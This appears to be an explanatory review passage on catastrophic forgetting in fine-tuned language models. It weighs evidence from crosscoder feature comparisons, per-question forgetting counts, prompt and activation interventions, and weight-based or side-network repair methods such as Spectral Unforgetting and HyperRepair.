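To compare features, Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders to reconstruct the activations of two models from one shared list of features, with a separate vector for each feature in each model. Let o_k and t_k be the sizes of feature k's vectors in the original and the fine-tuned model, each measured as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The researchers calculated

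NRN_k = t_k / (o_k + t_k)

This score, the normalised relative norm, is 0 if the feature exists only in the original model, 0.33 if fine-tuning halves the vector's size, 0.5 if the vector is the same size in both models, and 1 if the feature exists only in the fine-tuned model.

Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. But after SFT, a substantial number scored above 0.8, so their vectors were more than four times as large in the fine-tuned model, and some scored close to 1. A smaller but noticeable group scored close to 0, so SFT had apparently removed them or made them very faint. Reinforcement learning produced few features at either extreme. The same contrast appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in a crosscoder that compared the original, SFT and reinforcement learning versions together.

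The features that scored close to 0 after SFT are the most direct sign so far of fading in a large language model. The cause is unclear because Shi and colleagues did not test whether these features were irrelevant to mathematics, or whether the model had replaced them with others that serve the same function.

Shi and colleagues also followed the features through training, using a new crosscoder for each fifth of the run and listing the 50 features most specific to the fine-tuned model at each stage. Under SFT, many early features stayed on the list until the end. Under reinforcement learning, consecutive lists had almost nothing in common until late in training, which the researchers interpret as continuing reorganisation.

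This turnover could be an artifact of the method. Each stage had its own crosscoder, and Shi and colleagues warn that separately trained crosscoders may learn entirely different sets of features. Also, if reinforcement learning leaves nearly all features close to 0.5, small errors are enough to change which 50 rank highest.

### What a crosscoder can miss

A crosscoder can learn only features that are active in its training text, because learning an inactive feature would not improve the reconstruction. Shi and colleagues trained theirs on 200 million tokens of mathematics, science and programming solutions and another 200 million tokens of general text, which activates many features that mathematics problems do not.

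Rare features are still likely to be missing from the list. If a feature has a vector of length ℓ and is active with strength 1 on a fraction p of tokens, leaving it out adds roughly pℓ² to the average squared error. Leaving out a feature active on one token in ten therefore adds a million times as much error as leaving out an equally long one active on one token in ten million. The rarer feature would appear only about 20 times in the general half. Neither half focuses on agents calling tools, so a feature specific to irreversible actions may not be on the list.

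The method can also miss small changes in behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard crosscoders favour shared features because these account for most of the reconstruction error, while narrow fine-tuning causes small and rare shifts. The researchers added a second objective that requires a reserved part of the feature list to predict the difference between the two models' activations. To make such differences more common, they included text that each model had written in response to general prompts.

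The researchers tested the new method on ten models with narrow trained behaviours, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. In each model, it found features that strengthened or weakened the behaviour when manipulated. Earlier crosscoders did not find features with comparable effects. A standard crosscoder can therefore show two models as nearly identical when they differ in a way that matters. This weakens the finding about reinforcement learning more than the finding about SFT, because smaller changes are easier to miss.

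The opposite error is also possible, because Shi and colleagues used a kind of sparsity penalty that earlier work had shown can artificially shrink vectors and split what should be one feature. Kassem and colleagues avoid it for this reason. The penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model, so some of the features that seemed to disappear under SFT may be artefacts.

The NRN score also doesn't measure direction, so if fine-tuning rotates a vector without changing its size, the score stays at 0.5 even if later weights can no longer extract the feature. These crosscoders were also all applied only to a middle layer, whereas Masip and colleagues found the worst damage near the output of their small vision transformer. The comparison is therefore good evidence that common features in the middle of the network keep their strength under reinforcement learning, but much weaker evidence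 about rare features or readouts.

### Counting lost answers one by one

Test scores cover a wide range of knowledge, but averages can hide losses. If a model forgets 10 answers out of 100 and gains 10 others, its average stays the same. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared answers question by question. They counted a change from right to wrong over a stage of training as forgetting, and a change from wrong to right as backward transfer.

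On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. For a test with k options and accuracies of a before training and b after it, Harmon and colleagues subtract

(1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1)

from the share of forgotten answers. With four options and an accuracy of 80% both times, this removes 1.3 percentage points.

That correction may be too small. The researchers' own account of guessing implies that a model with 80% accuracy knows about 73% of the answers and guesses the remaining 27%. A quarter of those guesses are right. If the model guesses afresh on the same questions the second time, three quarters of the right guesses turn wrong, which is 5% of all questions. An unchanged model would then appear to have forgotten the answers to nearly 4% of the questions even after the correction. The formula in effect assumes that the questions a model cannot answer before training are unrelated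 to those it cannot answer afterwards.

Models often repeat their guesses, so the error is probably smaller. Harmon and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning hardly changed INTELLECT-2, yet the model forgot 1.3% and gained 1.4%. Differences of a point or two between models are therefore hard to interpret.

Harmon and colleagues studied nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. The table shows some of their results as percentages of all questions in each group, corrected for guessing.

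| Model | Training stage | Forgotten, all groups | Forgotten, culture | Forgotten, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Continued pretraining on code | 7.6 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.2 | 16.5 | 4.2 |
| LIMO (32B) | Reasoning, small dataset | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| R1 Distill Qwen (32B) | Reasoning, from a base model | 6.0 | 18.8 | 1.8 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning, from a base model | 5.4 | 15.7 | 1.5 |
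| OpenMath2 (8B) | Mathematics, large dataset | 28.8 | 49.9 | 17.1 |

The study describes most of this forgetting as low to moderate, and larger models usually forgot less. Gains often exceeded losses. QwQ-32B, for example, lost 5.4% of answers and gained 10.3%, with the largest gains in mathematics. Losses were highest in culture, where the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions lost 29% of its answers.

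The culture group contains only two tasks, one on whether statements about sport are plausible and one on film recommendations, although culture seems like knowledge that a reward for mathematics would leave unused. The more varied humanities and social science group, which includes history, law, philosophy and world religions, showed much smaller losses in the same kinds of model. QwQ-32B forgot 3.1% of that group. If training pruned all the knowledge it did not use, the losses should be more even.

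OpenMath2 was trained on a large mathematics dataset, yet it lost 17.1% of the mathematics answers, more than half of those that the earlier model had truly known by the researchers' estimate. Mathematics training is unlikely to have erased so much mathematical knowledge. A change in how the model answers multiple-choice questions is a more plausible cause.

### Whether reinforcement learning is gentler

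Harmon and colleagues put SFT and reinforcement learning into the same categories because the two led to similar forgetting and gains. This seems to conflict with the results of Shi and colleagues and the controlled experiments in *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, where reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than SFT.

The closest comparison in the table supports pooling the two kinds of model. Two models started from Qwen2.5-32B: QwQ-32B, which its developers present as a product of reinforcement learning, forgot 5.4%, and R1 Distill Qwen, which imitates another model's solutions, forgot 6.0%. The other models trained by reinforcement learning were at opposite extremes, with INTELLECT-2 forgetting 1.3% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose last stage used GRPO, forgetting 21.4%. After inspecting individual answers, the researchers attributed the high figure mainly to poor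 adherence to the prompt, including stretches of random multilingual text.

These are released models from different developers, so the data, learning rate and length of training vary along with the method. They show that a model trained by reinforcement learning can forget a lot and that one trained by SFT can forget little. They cannot show how much a model would have forgotten if the same developer had used the other method on the same problems. The controlled experiments are better evidence on that question. They also show that whether a method is labeled SFT or reinforcement learning matters less than one might think, because imitation causes little forgetting if its target stays close to what the model already does.

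Several SFT models in the study fit this explanation. The LIMO models, trained on small datasets, forgot roughly 3%. OpenThinker2-32B, trained on a broad mixture of data, forgot 2.9%. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a narrow collection of programming solutions forgot 17.7%. Harmon and colleagues caution that no single factor explained all the differences among models trained on large datasets.

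### Answers that come and go

Comparing only the start and end of a run misses solutions that the model finds and then loses in between. Harmon and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2025) on temporal forgetting, in which a model can no longer solve a problem that it solved at an earlier checkpoint. This occurred with SFT and GRPO and in models of several sizes. Li and colleagues proposed drawing answers from several recent checkpoints in turn, which recovers solutions that the final model no longer finds.

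Some temporal forgetting is to be expected even if nothing changes. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and researchers test it once at each of five checkpoints. The chance that it fails at the last one but succeeded at least once before is

½ × (1 − (½)⁴) ≈ 47%

Nearly half of such problems would look forgotten, even though the model's ability stayed the same. Testing each checkpoint many times would separate this noise from real changes in the probability of success.

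A real decline in performance need not involve any loss of features. If the probability of a correct solution falls from 60% to 40%, the most common answer may change from right to wrong, though the model can still produce both. In GRPO, drift between competing answers can cause this kind of shift.

When a model recovers an answer later in the run, it may have relearned it by training on the problem again. But if it never trained on that problem or anything equivalent, the knowledge behind the answer must have survived the period of failure. The models trained on invented biographies, for example, recovered lost facts without seeing them again.

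### Changing the prompt

If a fine-tuned model fails to give an answer under one prompt but gives it under another, that is strong evidence that the knowledge survived fine-tuning, because the weights are the same in both tests. The new prompt must not contain the answer. A few worked examples can teach a model the expected format, but not thousands of unrelated facts.

Harmon and colleagues found that models with continued pretraining on code appeared to have forgotten a great deal when tested with a simple chat prompt, but much of this apparent forgetting vanished when the prompt included a few examples. When asked about a president of the United States, a coding model might reply and then continue with program code, sometimes with the answer inside the code. Other models gave a number when the test required the letter of an option. The scoring program counted such answers as wrong.

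Harmon and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan concluded that fine-tuning distorts how a model infers its task rather than erasing its abilities. A model trained on mathematics might treat an ordinary question as the start of a calculation. If so, the features needed to answer it could be intact but unused.

If no prompt recovers an answer, the model may have lost the knowledge, or the researchers may not have found the right prompt.

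### Turning features up

Researchers can also change the activations instead of the prompt. Shi and colleagues set 16 features of the original Qwen2.5-7B to a high value. They chose features that were more active in the version trained by reinforcement learning on questions that it answered correctly and the original model got wrong. The table shows the results on all five tests, and the effect of switching the same features off in the trained version.

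| Test | Wrong answers corrected in the original | Right answers lost in the trained version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| HeadQA | 14.3% | 23.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| SciQ | 55.6% | 44.4% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the original model already had the necessary knowledge, but the support for this varies by test. The original model had got every question in the first column wrong. If the intervention only made it abandon its first choice and pick at random among the three other options, it would be right a third of the time. Only the results on ARC-Challenge and SciQ exceed that. Shi and colleagues also report that the features corrected 32.9% of wrong answers on PIQA, a test they had not used to find the features, but PIQA offers only two options, so changing a wrong answer always corrects it. Amplifying a random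 set of features would show how much of the effect comes from disrupting the model's first choice.

The experiment covered the original models and those trained by reinforcement learning. Testing the SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 30.1% on CommonsenseQA, would reveal the most about forgetting. If amplifying a few features restored its old answers, the model would clearly still have the knowledge but have lost access to it.

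### Brief retraining

Retraining is harder to interpret because it adds information. A model that is retrained on 100 forgotten facts and gets them right may have learned them from scratch, but if it also recovers 900 facts that it was not retrained on, those must have been in the model already. A model that relearns something much faster than a comparable model learns it for the first time has also probably kept part of it.

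The kind of retraining also matters. Fitting new readouts to frozen features, as Masip and colleagues did in their toy model, can repair readout misalignment but cannot repair damage to the features themselves.

### Repair with the original weights

Some newer methods repair a fine-tuned model without retraining it. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, start from the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights in each matrix:

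Δ = W_ft − W_base

Let Δ be the change in weights from fine-tuning. The method, which needs no data, splits Δ into components whose strengths are given by its singular values. It assumes that the new skill depends on a few strong components, while noise from random batches is spread over many weak ones. For a square matrix, it keeps only the components whose singular values exceed about 2.86 times the median. If the singular values were 9, 5, 1, 1 and 1, it would keep the first two. It then adds the components it keeps to the original weights.

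In one study, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested every resulting model on nine unrelated benchmarks, for a total of 126 comparisons. Scores fell by at least three points in 30 comparisons, rose by at least three in 55, and changed by less than that in 41. Thirteen of the 14 models got worse on at least one benchmark, sometimes drastically. After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 93.0% to 1.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

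A general pressure against unused abilities does not easily explain this pattern of a few severe losses among many gains. Interference or a changed way of answering explains it better. Fine-tuning also affected refusals, although none of the tasks involved them. When Qwen3.5-4B learned to resolve ambiguous pronouns, its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 81.0%.

On average, the repair recovered 81% of the losses, while the models kept 73% of their incidental gains and 97% of their performance on the fine-tuning task. It recovered about 88% of the GSM8K loss, which brings that score back to roughly 82%. The refusal rate in the pronoun example rose to 94.5%.

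These results don't prove that the fine-tuned weights had kept the lost abilities. The method adds the filtered update to the original weights, so the abilities may come back from there. Discarding all of Δ would undo the fine-tuning and restore every lost ability. A plain weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights also recovered 76% of the losses, though it kept only 56% of the incidental gains.

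The repair shows that most of the damage was unnecessary, because the models could keep nearly all of the new skill without the part of the update that had harmed the old ones. This counts against the idea that the new skill required the space that the old ones occupied. Abro and Tahir attribute the harmful part to noise that the training objective does not penalize, but their results do not establish this, since the weak components could also contain small systematic changes that the new task did not require.

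Mixing in the original weights does not always work. When Harmon and colleagues averaged OpenThinker3-7B with the model it came from, the resulting model often repeated words without reaching an answer. They suspect the two sets of weights had drifted too far apart. Both parent models worked well, so this failure does not show whether either had lost knowledge.

### Repair without changing the fine-tuned weights

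A method that leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged gives better evidence about what that model still contains. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small side network to the fine-tuned model, with about 10 million parameters, or 0.13% of the model's size. The side network takes the activations of several layers as input and adds a correction to the last layer's activation, just before the output. A gate switches the correction on for general prompts and off for prompts from the fine-tuning task.

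The researchers trained side networks for nine fine-tuned models, using general questions with known answers. They then trained another network to predict which side network a fine-tuned model needs from how its activations differ from the original model's. This let them repair models fine-tuned on other tasks without further training. Across six such models and 15 general tests, the repaired models averaged 93.4% of the original models' score.

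The individual results behind the average differ widely, as the next table shows. One fine-tuning task was to classify contract clauses, and the other was to recognise the intention behind voice commands. MATH contains competition problems, while HumanEval and MBPP test programming.

| Model | Fine-tuning task | Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contract clauses | MATH | 39.3 | 3.6 | 39.4 |
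| Qwen2.5-7B | Voice commands | MATH | 39.3 | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Voice commands | MBPP | 63.8 | 0.0 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Contract clauses | MATH | 19.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Contract clauses | HumanEval | 36.6 | 0.0 | 14.6 |

A side network this small could hardly solve competition problems by itself. So when Qwen's score rises from 0 to 35.8, the fine-tuned model must still be doing most of the computation, even though its final output had stopped using it. The side network also reads earlier layers, so the relevant features may have faded from the last layer but survived in earlier ones.

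However, part of the improvement is new learning. On one multiple-choice test, a repaired Qwen model scored 70.4 and the original scored 51.4, so the labelled examples had taught the side network something the original did not do. Some of the recovered points may also come from new learning.

All these models used LoRA, so removing its small additions to the weights would restore the original model exactly. But scores on MATH fell to zero while the additions were active. A model can therefore fail to use an ability even when all its original weights are still stored. A change to the weights also does not prove that an ability is gone.

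In some cases the repair recovered almost nothing. Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 64.0 on another multiple-choice test and fell to 28.1 after learning to classify contract clauses. The repair raised this only to 28.4. The same side network had recovered about half of the loss on MATH, so it was not generally ineffective. Either the features needed for the multiple-choice test no longer reached any layer that the side network reads, or they did and the side network had not learned to use them. Tang and colleagues predicted this side network from other models' repairs. Training one directly on the damaged model would be a stricter test, and if that also failed, a real loss of features would become the more likely explanation.
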